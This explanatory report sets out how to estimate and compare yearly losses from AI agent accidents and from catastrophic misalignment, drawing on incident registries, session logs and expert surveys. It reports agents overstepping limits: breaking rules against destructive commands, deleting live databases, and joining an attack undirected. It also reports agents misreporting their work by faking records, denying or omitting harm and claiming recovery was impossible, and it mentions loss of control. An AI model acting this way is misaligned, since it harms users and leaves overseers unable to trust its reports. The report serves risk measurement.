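# Routine AI agent accidents and rare catastrophic misalignment: how to estimate and compare their expected harm

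## The two risks and what it takes to compare them

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with limited human involvement, such as running commands, editing files or moving money. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that the company later got its data back. In a loss-of-control catastrophe, AI systems would act outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Such an event could kill millions of people or, as some experts warn, everyone.

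Losses like the one at PocketOS happen often enough to count, although records of them are incomplete. No loss-of-control catastrophe has occurred, so estimates of its probability rest on theory, experiments and expert judgement. Comparing the expected harm from the two therefore means comparing estimates based on different kinds of evidence.

### Terms and formulas

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by people from insurers, universities and AI companies, lays out a plan for insuring AI agents. It describes an agent as a system that takes high-level instructions in ordinary language, forms a plan and acts on it. The ability to act separates an agent from a chatbot. A chatbot that invents a refund policy does damage once a customer relies on it, while an agent with permission to issue refunds can pay the money out by itself.

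An accident is harm that an agent causes during ordinary use through error or poor judgement, with no attacker and no persistent goal opposed to its users. Misalignment means that an agent pursues an aim its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It does not require malice. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the analogy of people who cut down a rainforest and harm the animals without wishing to. Neither term covers deliberate misuse of AI by criminals or hostile states.

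To put a number on accidents, an analyst needs their frequency (how many loss events occur per unit of use or per year) and their severity (how much one event costs, in money or human harm). Frequency in turn depends on exposure, the amount of agent activity that could go wrong. The basic formula is:

expected yearly loss = exposure × accident rate × average cost per accident

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents perform 10 million tasks a year, that one task in 100,000 ends in an accident, and that the average accident costs $5,000. The company should expect 100 accidents a year and a loss of $500,000. Exposure (the number of tasks) and the accident rate should be estimated separately because they can move in opposite directions. If the accident rate halves while the number of tasks triples, the expected yearly loss rises by half.

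Trout and colleagues build their insurance pricing formula around the same product of severity, probability and usage. They regard company size and revenue, the usual proxies for exposure, as crude, because a firm that occasionally has an AI system summarise documents may have the same revenue as one that runs fleets of customer-service agents. They would rather measure usage by counting calls to the underlying model.

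For catastrophe the formula has only two terms:

expected yearly loss = yearly probability × loss if it happens

This is the accident formula with exposure and rate combined into one number. Exposure times rate gives the expected number of events in a year, which for very rare events is almost equal to the probability of at least one. Analysts combine the terms because there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate per task. It is also doubtful that the danger grows in proportion to the number of tasks, since one very capable system might add more risk than a million routine tasks.

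Expected loss is the average of all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, so two very different risks can have the same expected loss. A thousand accidents a year at $1 million each have an expected loss of $1 billion a year, as does a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. After ten years, the accidents would have cost about $10 billion, and everyone would know it, but there is a 99% chance that the catastrophe would not yet have happened.

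### Cause and size

Accidents and misalignment can each cause either a small loss or a catastrophe, though discussion of AI risk tends to pair accidents with small losses and misalignment with catastrophes.

| | Small loss | Catastrophic loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | An agent mistakes live files for temporary ones and deletes them | Agents that help run many power grids make the same error on the same day |
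| **Misalignment** | An agent rigs a test so that its faulty code appears to pass | Agents escape human control and pursue an aim of their own at enormous human cost |

Ordinary software has already caused a very large accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars in US losses, and they expect concentration among AI suppliers to make comparable events possible. The crash didn't require any person or AI to have the wrong aims. By contrast, an agent that games a test has done something its developers would reject, but it may waste only an hour of an engineer's time.

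The harm from an accident often depends on things that have little to do with the agent. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, accepted an agent's deletion command without asking for confirmation and stored the backups in the same place as the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Railway's design more than the agent. If there had been a recent backup elsewhere, the same command would have been a nuisance.

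The cause of an accident is harder to establish than its size. The PocketOS agent had a rule against running destructive commands without the user's approval. While working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, it ran into a problem with login credentials and deleted a storage volume to get past it. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the agent as "mistakenly" deleting the data, while the Tom's Hardware headline describes it as going "rogue".

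Both descriptions are partly right. The agent was trying to finish its task and was wrong about what the command would do, which points to an accident. But it also broke an explicit rule because the rule kept it from finishing the task. If training has given the model a general tendency to put completion above restrictions, its developers did not want that tendency, and it will show up again in other settings. The model's explanation does not settle which description fits better, because the model produced it on request afterwards and it may not match the process that led to the deletion. Logs of the agent's actions would be better evidence, and repeated runs would be better still. If the agent stops once it has correct information about the volume, it was probably in error, but if it deletes the volume anyway, a mistaken belief about the volume does not explain the deletion.

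Whether a case counts as an accident or as misalignment also depends on the definition. Trout and colleagues define an "alignment failure" as any pursuit of objectives that diverge from what the developer or customer intended, even if the cause is a simple misunderstanding. They include a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite orders to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. Under the narrower definition of misalignment given above, the deletion could still be an accident, but the fake records are much harder to explain as an error.

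How an incident is labeled hardly affects the total financial loss, since a deleted database costs the same whatever the cause. But the label matters a great deal to anyone who uses small incidents as evidence about catastrophic misalignment, because a count of clumsy mistakes would support different conclusions from a count of broken rules. It is sensible to keep doubtful cases in a separate group and run the estimate with and without them.

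### Where catastrophe begins

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which respondents answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability of outcomes in different severity bands over the five years to late 2030. A "catastrophic" outcome meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. Among the lower bands, "severe" meant up to 1 million deaths or $100 million to $10 billion in losses, and "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses.

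Insurers call much smaller events catastrophic, starting at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, according to Trout and colleagues. Trout and colleagues reserve "societal-scale" for losses above $50 billion, where they expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover. A $1 billion loss is therefore catastrophic to an insurer but only severe on the Delphi scale, and a $60 billion loss is societal-scale but still below the Delphi study's top band. Based on the Delphi figures for deaths and money, a workable general definition of a catastrophe is an event with more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

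The two halves of that definition are not equivalent, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this about their severity scale in general. Treating them as equal would value a life at $100,000, far less than safety regulators in rich countries do. For example, Trout and colleagues put United States losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001 at roughly $150 billion in 2026 dollars, enough to count as a catastrophe, but the attacks killed about 3,000 people, less than a three-hundredth of the threshold for deaths.

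A lower threshold includes more events and so raises the probability. Saeri and colleagues make this point about earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The study's own categories also mix causes. "Dangerous capabilities", one of its highest-rated risks, covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so the experts' probability for it can't serve as the probability of misalignment in the catastrophe formula.

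### Four conditions for a fair comparison

The two estimates need the same period, the same unit of harm and the same baseline, and both should be ranges instead of single numbers.

Accident losses are usually reported as yearly totals, while catastrophe forecasts cover anything from five years to a century. If the risk were constant, a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years would be about 2.1% a year. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament that gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, or about 0.04% a year on the same assumption. Assuming constant risk simplifies the conversion, but it is doubtful for AI. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so neither the accident rate nor the chance of catastrophe in one year reliably predicts the next year's.

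Both risks have to be measured in the same unit, whether money, lives or a combination of the two at a stated exchange rate, and both estimates have to include the same kinds of loss. Trout and colleagues attribute $14 billion of the $150 billion in losses from September 11 to loss of life and $42 billion to property. Most of the rest was lost economic activity. An analyst who includes such knock-on losses for a catastrophe should include them for accidents too. At PocketOS, that would mean counting the hours that rental businesses spent rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails.

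For the baseline, Marklund and colleagues take the value the world would have if nobody deployed the agent, and they call anything below it detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below it too, so they add a lower reference point, "orthogonal value". This is roughly what the world would be worth if its state bore no relation to human preferences, as if nobody had ever arranged any of it to suit people. How catastrophic an outcome is depends on how far it falls from the first value towards the second, which one can write as a fraction:

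(baseline value − value with the agent) ÷ (baseline value − orthogonal value)

The vase scores close to zero, and an agent that undid all the benefits of past human effort would score about one. Nobody can calculate orthogonal value for the real world, but the no-agent baseline still applies. Without agents, people would do much of the same work and make mistakes too. Subtracting the harm from those mistakes gives the net harm from agent accidents, and the catastrophe estimate should likewise include only the risk that agents add. Marklund and colleagues measure total value, in which an agent's useful work can outweigh a broken vase, whereas expected loss leaves benefits out. The comparison should therefore include benefits for both risks or for neither.

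The baseline also includes assumptions about safeguards. Saeri and colleagues asked for each probability twice, once assuming no additional measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. For some risks, the average answer was about ten percentage points lower with the added measures.

Estimates of catastrophic risk are very uncertain, which is easy to miss when they are given as single numbers. In the scenario without new measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval looks narrow because it describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts can disagree far more widely. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. Multiplying an uncertain probability by an uncertain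 loss gives an even wider range. To use invented figures, if the yearly probability is between 0.01% and 1% and the loss is between $100 billion and $10 trillion, the expected yearly loss is between $10 million and $100 billion.

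## Counting agent accidents

An accident rate is a fraction:

accident rate = number of accidents ÷ exposure

Road safety agencies can calculate deaths per mile driven because they have police records of fatal crashes and survey estimates of how far people drive. Counts of AI agent accidents have to come from news stories, bug reports and social media posts, which cover an unknown share of the total. Most data on how much agents are used is in the private logs of the companies that run the models. Public data therefore give a fair picture of what kinds of accidents happen, but almost no information about how often they happen per task.

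Without exposure, a rising count is hard to interpret, because the number of accidents on public record is the product of three things:

recorded accidents = exposure × accident rate × share of accidents that reach the record

If the number of reported accidents doubles, agents may be doing twice as much work or causing twice as many accidents per task, or people may have become twice as likely to report them.

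### Lists of incidents

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidate events and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

Only 92 of the 487 are accidents, meaning failures without an adversary, and 87 of those caused real harm. Of the rest, 285 are security flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated, only five of which had real consequences, and 110 are attacks or attempted attacks. According to the registry's own breakdown, only 38 of the 92 accidents involve a generative AI system that acted by itself, and 34 of those caused harm. Most of the other 54 involve physical autonomous machines that run on other kinds of AI.

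Near misses rarely become public, so "87 of 92" is not evidence that agent failures nearly always do damage. Kumar and colleagues warn against using any of their counts as a failure rate. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis, and data on reversibility and financial loss were too sparse to use. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

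In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built a second catalogue, ROGUE-AI. They used AI agents to search the web for reports and compare each one with the most detailed source available. Of 253 reports, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name, and two contradicted their own sources. One of the two was a news story that an AI agent had wiped a completed season of a Swedish TV series, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that people had made the mistake.

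The final catalogue has 199 incidents. Those with an attacker rose from 50 in 2025 to 59 in the first ten months of 2026, while those without one rose from 13 to 77. This second count is on pace for about 92 in the full year, or seven times the 2025 figure. It could grow that much with no change in the accident rate if, for example, agent use grew 4.5-fold and incidents became 1.6 times as likely to reach the catalogue (both figures are invented).

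The "no attacker" category is also broader than "accident". Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 62 caused harm in real use, and most of the rest come from AI companies' own evaluations. The catalogue includes an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which about 700 agents from an OpenAI security test joined without any person directing them to. Few people would call that an error in ordinary use. The catalogue counts it as one incident, the same as a single user's loss of some photos.

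Cyera, a data-security vendor, published a third list. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started from 7,246 public reports, verified 344 as relevant to businesses and found no attacker in 188 of those. The three main categories have 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 rather than 188. Overlap between categories could explain the excess, but the article does not mention any. The text also lists 65 cases of deletion and 19 of financial harm, while the chart shows 69 and 10. The list is useful as a collection of cases, but its proportions are unreliable.

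The lists also give different counts for 2025. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November, about twice the number of cases without an attacker that Wang and colleagues found for the whole year. The two teams searched different places and applied different rules.

Adding the lists together would count well-known accidents several times. Statisticians can sometimes use a method called capture-recapture, which estimates how many cases two lists have both missed from how much the lists overlap. In its simplest form, the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. That assumption fails here because the lists tend to include the same famous accidents and may all miss obscure ones, so the method would probably underestimate the number of missing cases.

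### Bug reports

Many accidents involving coding agents are first reported on GitHub, where programmers share code and post problems as "issues". Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from 13 repositories. Three AI models voted on which issues described safety problems, leaving 789. Human reviewers confirmed 547 failures and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity.

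In those ratings, "critical" means immediate, irreversible harm, and the examples include 3,000 lines of deleted code and $2,400 in wasted cloud fees. "High" means severe damage that people can repair with a lot of manual work. A critical failure can therefore cost hundreds of times less than the $1 million minimum for the expert survey's "substantial" band.

The 547 failures make up 3.3% of the issues, but this is a share of bug reports and doesn't measure the share of tasks that go wrong. Comparisons between types of task have the same problem. Bug fixing and system setup account for more than 65% of the failures, which may be because they are especially dangerous or because they are most of what people ask coding agents to do.

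*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies damage to files using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, about 70% of them from GitHub. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Among the incidents and attacks whose recoverability could be judged, 40% of the harms were unrecoverable (23% were total losses of data and 17% were partial). That figure includes leaks as well as deletions, and a leaked password counts as unrecoverable because nobody can take it back.

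### Counting against sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, provide the denominator that the registries lack. They analysed 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from developers who had made their logs public. Using an AI model, they searched each session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. They call these episodes "misalignment", but they include ordinary bugs and misunderstandings as well as broken rules.

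They found 16,118 such episodes, most of which cost the developer only time and trust. In 1,372, the agent damaged code, a project or an outside system, and in 11 of those the damage was hard to reverse. Dividing by the number of sessions gives two rates:

1,372 ÷ 20,574 ≈ 6.7 damaging episodes per 100 sessions

11 ÷ 20,574 ≈ 5 hard-to-reverse episodes per 10,000 sessions

The second rate is close to what an accident analyst wants, but it is uncertain. It rests on only 11 events, so chance alone gives it a range of roughly 3 to 10 per 10,000. Errors in the severity labels could matter more. In a test sample, the AI model's severity rating matched the experts' only 64% of the time. If one in 100 of the 1,361 episodes labelled "easily reversed" was hard to reverse, the rate would more than double. The developers were also volunteers and probably early adopters, so the rate may not hold for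 private company work.

The choice of denominator can change which product looks safer. Some sessions took place in a code editor, where developers tend to work closely with the agent, and others on the command line, where they tend to hand over broader tasks. The first row below comes directly from Tang and colleagues, and the other two follow from their percentages.

| | Code editor | Command line |
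|---|---|---|
| Episodes per user message | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Episodes per session | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Hard-to-reverse episodes per 10,000 sessions | 4 | 7 |

The editor looks more than twice as bad per message. The gap is much smaller per session, and for serious damage the order reverses, although the last row is based on only five and six events. Analysts should choose the unit of exposure before looking at the results, and it should match the usage figure they will later multiply by the rate.

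Wang and colleagues instead measured how often agents cause an accident once they have met a known hazard, such as a test suite connected to the live database. They rebuilt reported incidents as offline simulations and ran five current models in them. In the simulations without an attacker, the models caused the reported harm in 20% to 31% of sessions, depending on the model. With the hazard removed, the models did so in 1% or less. To estimate an accident rate, one would have to multiply the chance of an accident given a hazard by how often agents meet such hazards in ordinary work, which nobody has measured.

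### Which accidents go missing

Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of harms were unrecoverable. In the session logs, 11 of 1,372 damaging episodes (0.8%) were hard to reverse. The two studies define harm differently, and the 40% includes attacks, but selective reporting probably explains much of the fifty-fold gap. People are more likely to publicly report a wiped drive than a bad edit they can undo in a minute.

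Frequency and severity have to come from the same population of events, or at least from populations with the same threshold for including an event. Suppose an analyst takes the frequency of damage from the session logs (6.7 per 100 sessions) and the share that is permanent from the public reports (40%). The result is about 270 permanent losses per 10,000 sessions, while the session logs alone give an estimate of about five.

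Silent damage, by contrast, may never be reported. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that set up a needlessly expensive database without warning the developer, who discovered it from the bill six months later. In the file-damage reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. Users noticed at once in 83% of the cases with information on this point, but that share may be too high because users who never notice damage can't report it. The 8% of cases in which the affected user stayed unaware are known because security researchers reported them.

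*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes involving AI agents from GitHub issues. No one described noticing a problem before the agent began to act, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after the damage was done. Yan chose well-documented cases, so these proportions do not generalise.

An agent's own summary is not a reliable way for users to learn of an accident. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. A user who relied on those messages would not have known there was any harm to report. Session logs do not solve this problem, since Tang and colleagues could count only problems that the developer raised in the conversation.

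Reporting effort also changes over time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents involving all kinds of AI in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the legal thresholds for mandatory reporting are high. Trout and colleagues note that growing interest in AI leads to more reports, while accidents that have become routine may stop making the news. They suspect that underreporting is the stronger effect.

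Coding agents are probably overrepresented as well, because their users can complain publicly, for example on issue trackers. A bank whose agent miscalculates customers' fees has no public issue tracker and has good reasons not to publicize such errors.

### The incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues wanted an AI counterpart to deaths per mile driven. The available data couldn't support an absolute rate, so they asked only whether incidents were growing faster or slower than use. They set each data series to 1 in 2023, then averaged the series into one index of incidents and one of use.

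From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year, which means that it doubled each year. The usage index grew by about 350% a year, which means that it multiplied by 4.5. After two years, the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to:

(2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 0.20

The unrounded incident index reached 3.77 and the unrounded usage index 19.26, a ratio of 19.6%. On this measure, incidents per unit of use fell by about four-fifths, although the number of incidents nearly quadrupled.

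The result cannot serve as an accident rate for agents because of what goes into the incident index. It averages four series:

- reports about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on the news
- lawsuits involving generative AI, some of them about copyright
- OpenAI's figures on legal notices, content moderation and reports to a US child-protection centre
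- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports to the same centre

The company figures mostly reflect what users tried to do. The incident index rises if a company bans 10,000 spammers, even though no agent has made a mistake, but if an agent deletes a customer's database, the index rises only if the story reaches the incident database or a court. The usage index has a similar mismatch because it consists largely of consumer chatbot figures, although Trout and colleagues give double weight to business spending on AI models.

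Trout and colleagues tested the result by removing one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions, so the decline does not depend on a single source. But this test can't establish that the sources measure accidents, because every version draws on the same unsuitable set. Only one of their comparisons takes incidents and usage from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell only to 87.5% of its starting level. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that better detection of misuse may account for part of the difference.

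Tang and colleagues found that problems per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, although broken constraints and false reports of success made up a growing share of them. This independent finding makes it plausible that agents go wrong less often per unit of use than they used to. But we can't calculate the size of the decline since 2023, the index's base year, because nobody measured the agent accident rate that year.

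### What developers and regulators could add

The companies that run the models can see far more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are actions that agents take through software, such as running code or sending a message. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

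These figures measure exposure to serious accidents. To get an accident rate, one would also need to know how many of the irreversible actions were mistakes:

irreversible accidents per action = share of actions that are irreversible × share of those that are mistaken

If one in 1,000 irreversible actions were mistaken (an invented figure), there would be about eight irreversible accidents per million tool calls. Anthropic measured only the share of tool calls that are irreversible. Its data cover one provider, were classified by its own model Claude, mix tests with real work, and could not be linked into whole sessions. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on facts outside the log, such as where PocketOS's hosting company kept the backups.

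Anthropic later analyzed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, in about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. If the rate from Tang and colleagues' volunteers applied to those sessions, about 200 hard-to-reverse episodes would have occurred in a single product over seven months. That is more than twice the number of incidents without an attacker in either the Agent Incident Registry or ROGUE-AI. The extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that the public lists may capture only a small share of the total.

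New reporting rules could fill some of the gaps. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, similar to US rules for cyberattacks on listed companies. They also propose a voluntary, anonymised database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use that system to report errors and near misses in confidence, including many that would otherwise stay private. A similar system for agents could collect the near misses and embarrassing mistakes that companies now keep to themselves.

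A voluntary reporting system for AI agents would not produce an accident rate. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns that its own voluntary aviation reports cannot show how often problems occur or reveal a stable trend. Aviation's accident rates are instead based on accident reports that operators must file by law and official figures on flights and hours flown. A comparable rate for AI agents would require mandatory reports of accidents above a fixed threshold of harm, along with usage figures for the same products and period. If the threshold were too high, the reports would leave out most of the everyday losses.

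Standard reporting forms would also help. According to Wang and colleagues, public reports seldom include the model version, the agent's instructions or the agent's input just before the harmful step. In 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources did not show whether any safeguard had worked.

Even complete reporting would miss the accidents that nobody notices. A developer could look for those by picking sessions at random and comparing files, databases and account balances before and after the agent's work. Wang and colleagues do something similar in their simulations, where a program checks the final state of the system without using the agent's account of what it did.

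## Putting a cost on accidents and adding up a year

Estimating the yearly loss from accidents requires their average cost as well as their rate. Public data on cost are even scarcer than data on frequency. The loss figures in the Agent Incident Registry were too sparse for Kumar and colleagues to use, and Trout and colleagues write that, as far as they know, public incident databases "rarely if ever" give exact dollar costs.

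Severity ratings do not supply the missing cost figures. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 coding-agent failures, of which 411 degraded a system, 170 lost data and 101 breached security. Some failures did more than one of these, and none of the counts can be converted into a monetary cost.

### The parts of the cost

Some of the loss from an accident falls on the organisation that runs the agent, and some falls on its customers or the public.

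| Part of the cost | How to estimate it | What usually becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted charges | Amount billed minus what the work should have cost | Sometimes an exact figure, since there is an invoice |
| Repair time | Hours of work × hourly cost of labour | Sometimes the hours or days, rarely the money |
| Downtime | Lost income and idle time per hour × length of the outage | Often the length, almost never the cost |
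| Lost data | Cost of re-creating the data, or income lost without them | A count of files or lines of code |
| Harm to third parties | Customers' extra work and lost income | Complaints and anecdotes |
| Legal cost | Lawyers' fees, fines and compensation | The claim, but often not the settlement |
| Injury or death | Medical costs, lost income and a stated value per life | The event, and sometimes the sum a plaintiff wants |
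| Errors found late or never | Audits of randomly chosen finished work | Almost nothing |

The last row could be large. A company whose agent overpays suppliers by 1% for a year loses money even if nobody records an accident.

Adding up the rows can count the same harm twice. If an agent's error costs a customer $10,000 and the company pays the customer $10,000 in compensation, the total harm is still $10,000, plus the cost of settling the dispute, because the payment only changes who bears the loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI providers commonly disclaim responsibility for knock-on losses, so the loss often stays with the user.

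### Accidents with a bill

Accidents are easiest to price when an agent overspends on computing. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case in which the agent Claude Code chose a business-grade database at $375 a month for a 35-megabyte dataset and duplicated other services. The bill came to $2,400 for work that should have cost about $30, so the loss was about $2,370, not counting any time spent fixing the problem.

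What to count as the cost is less obvious in a case from May 2026. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent rented five large servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to scan a hobbyist computer network. It ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours on a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The agent's operator asked the community for donations, and AWS cut the bill to $1,894.

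The operator lost $1,894 at most. AWS gave up the other $4,637 in revenue, but its actual cost was the electricity and the use of machines that might otherwise have been idle. An estimate of the loss to society would use that actual cost, which is probably well below the list price, while an estimate of users' losses would use the final bill. Most news coverage leads with the original bill.

An accounting agent at a financial company ran up a larger bill, according to Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, which cites press coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. The agent found a corrupted ledger entry and repeatedly tried to fix it, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live business transactions, which may have cost more, but Churchill gives no figure.

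The three original bills average about $19,600, and the $50,000 one makes up 85% of the total. This average can't be used to estimate the cost of a typical accident, because people publicise bills that shock them and most accidents don't involve overspending of this kind. Overspending is the easiest type of accident to price, but it is one of the least common among reported failures. Al Hasan and Biswas put only two of their 547 failures in the category for oversized cloud resources, compared with 134 in the category for destroying code, files or other data without permission.

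### Deletions and outages

Reports of deletions usually describe the damage in files, lines or hours. After the deletion at PocketOS, founder Jer Crane worked two days straight to restore service from a three-month-old backup and recent transaction records, according to the AI Incident Database's *Here we go again* (2026), a copy of a PC Gamer article. Crane wrote that every customer was doing emergency manual work. Railway later recovered a more recent backup. None of these accounts gives the loss in dollars.

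Most of that loss may have fallen on PocketOS's customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Crane's 48 hours were worth $100 each and that 100 rental businesses each spent 20 hours on repairs at $30 an hour. Crane's time would be worth $4,800 and the customers' time $60,000. An estimate that counted only PocketOS's time would miss more than 90% of the total, and neither figure includes lost rentals.

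First reports can also overstate how much data an accident destroyed. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, and told him that restoring it was impossible. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. The AI-generated text in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* still refers to "permanent data loss". An analyst who relied on that entry would count the cost of rebuilding a database, when the actual harm was probably closer to some hours of disruption and cleanup. The OECD entry on PocketOS likewise reports significant data loss without mentioning the later recovery.

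An agent's account of an accident can also affect the accident's cost. In the Replit case, if Lemkin had believed the agent, he might never have recovered the data.

The number of files deleted is a poor measure of harm. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged deletion by Claude Code, but 48,000 files could be years of irreplaceable work or software components that anyone can download again. Vanlightly describes a smaller case in which Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, failed to create a folder and then destroyed a user's files by trying to move them there one by one. The loss may have been trivial because the user was only trying out the tool, but the same error would have been disastrous if the files had been a company's only copy of its accounts.

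The time needed to redo the work is a better measure. One developer in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection lost 3,421 lines of working code, or 23 days of work. At an assumed $400 a day, that is $9,200.

The length of an outage can mislead in the same way. The AI Incident Database includes press coverage of a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025, which the Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, blamed on Amazon's coding agent Kiro. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working in.

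Amazon disputes this and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Its statement doesn't include a duration or a cost. Amazon has an obvious interest in playing the event down, but if its description of the scope is right, 13 hours without Cost Explorer probably cost customers far less per hour than the PocketOS outage. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which takes up engineers' time. An analyst should record that time as a prevention cost, separate from accident losses.

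The deleted season of a Swedish edition of *The Challenge* is another disputed case. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup failed but the raw footage survived, so the producers have to edit the whole season again. The loss would include months of editing work and the effects of any delay to the broadcast. The article gives no cost figure, and the loss may not belong in a total for agents because the broadcaster blames people for the mistake.

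The same action can be harmless or ruinous, so Xu and colleagues estimate cost from both what an agent did and what it had access to. They sort each action in the agent's log by type, then score it on features such as how irreversible it is and how much it could affect. An action that scores zero for irreversibility adds nothing to the loss. They then combine the score with the value of the customer's systems and the terms of an insurance contract to calculate an expected loss.

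In a simulated set of customers, prices based only on the AI product were wrong by an average of $17,700 per episode. Adding the log and the customer's details reduced that error to $569. This supports the idea that cost depends heavily on where an agent works, but the dollar figures don't measure real accidents. Xu and colleagues chose the asset values and severity rules, and the losses they tried to predict came from those same rules, so some of the improvement results from how they designed the simulation. They used simulations because there is no history of settled insurance claims for AI agents yet.

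### Lawsuits over deaths and false statements

The largest losses on public record come from lawsuits over chatbots and AI search results, which mostly do not involve agents. According to Trout and colleagues, US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over false claims that Google's AI search feature allegedly made about it, and said it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the growing number of wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

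In a typical case of this kind, the harm came from something a person read, and the AI system did not act through tools, so these losses should be left out of a total for agent accidents. They are still evidence of what a particular harm costs once it has happened, because a false statement about a company can do the same damage if an agent publishes it. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar approach for insurers, who could estimate the cost of AI incidents from the cost of similar incidents that did not involve AI.

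The sums in lawsuits are an imperfect measure of harm. A plaintiff's claim is an allegation rather than a court's finding, and many cases settle privately, months or years after the event. Settlements also reflect who is paying. Trout and colleagues expect large settlements partly because the defendants are wealthy, but a defendant's wealth does not affect how much harm a death causes.

Even a small number of deaths could change the yearly total. If agents caused 100 deaths a year and an analyst valued each at $10 million (both figures are invented), the loss would be $1 billion, the same as from a million accidents that cost $1,000 each. Analysts should therefore say when an estimate covers only financial losses.

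### What company surveys can support

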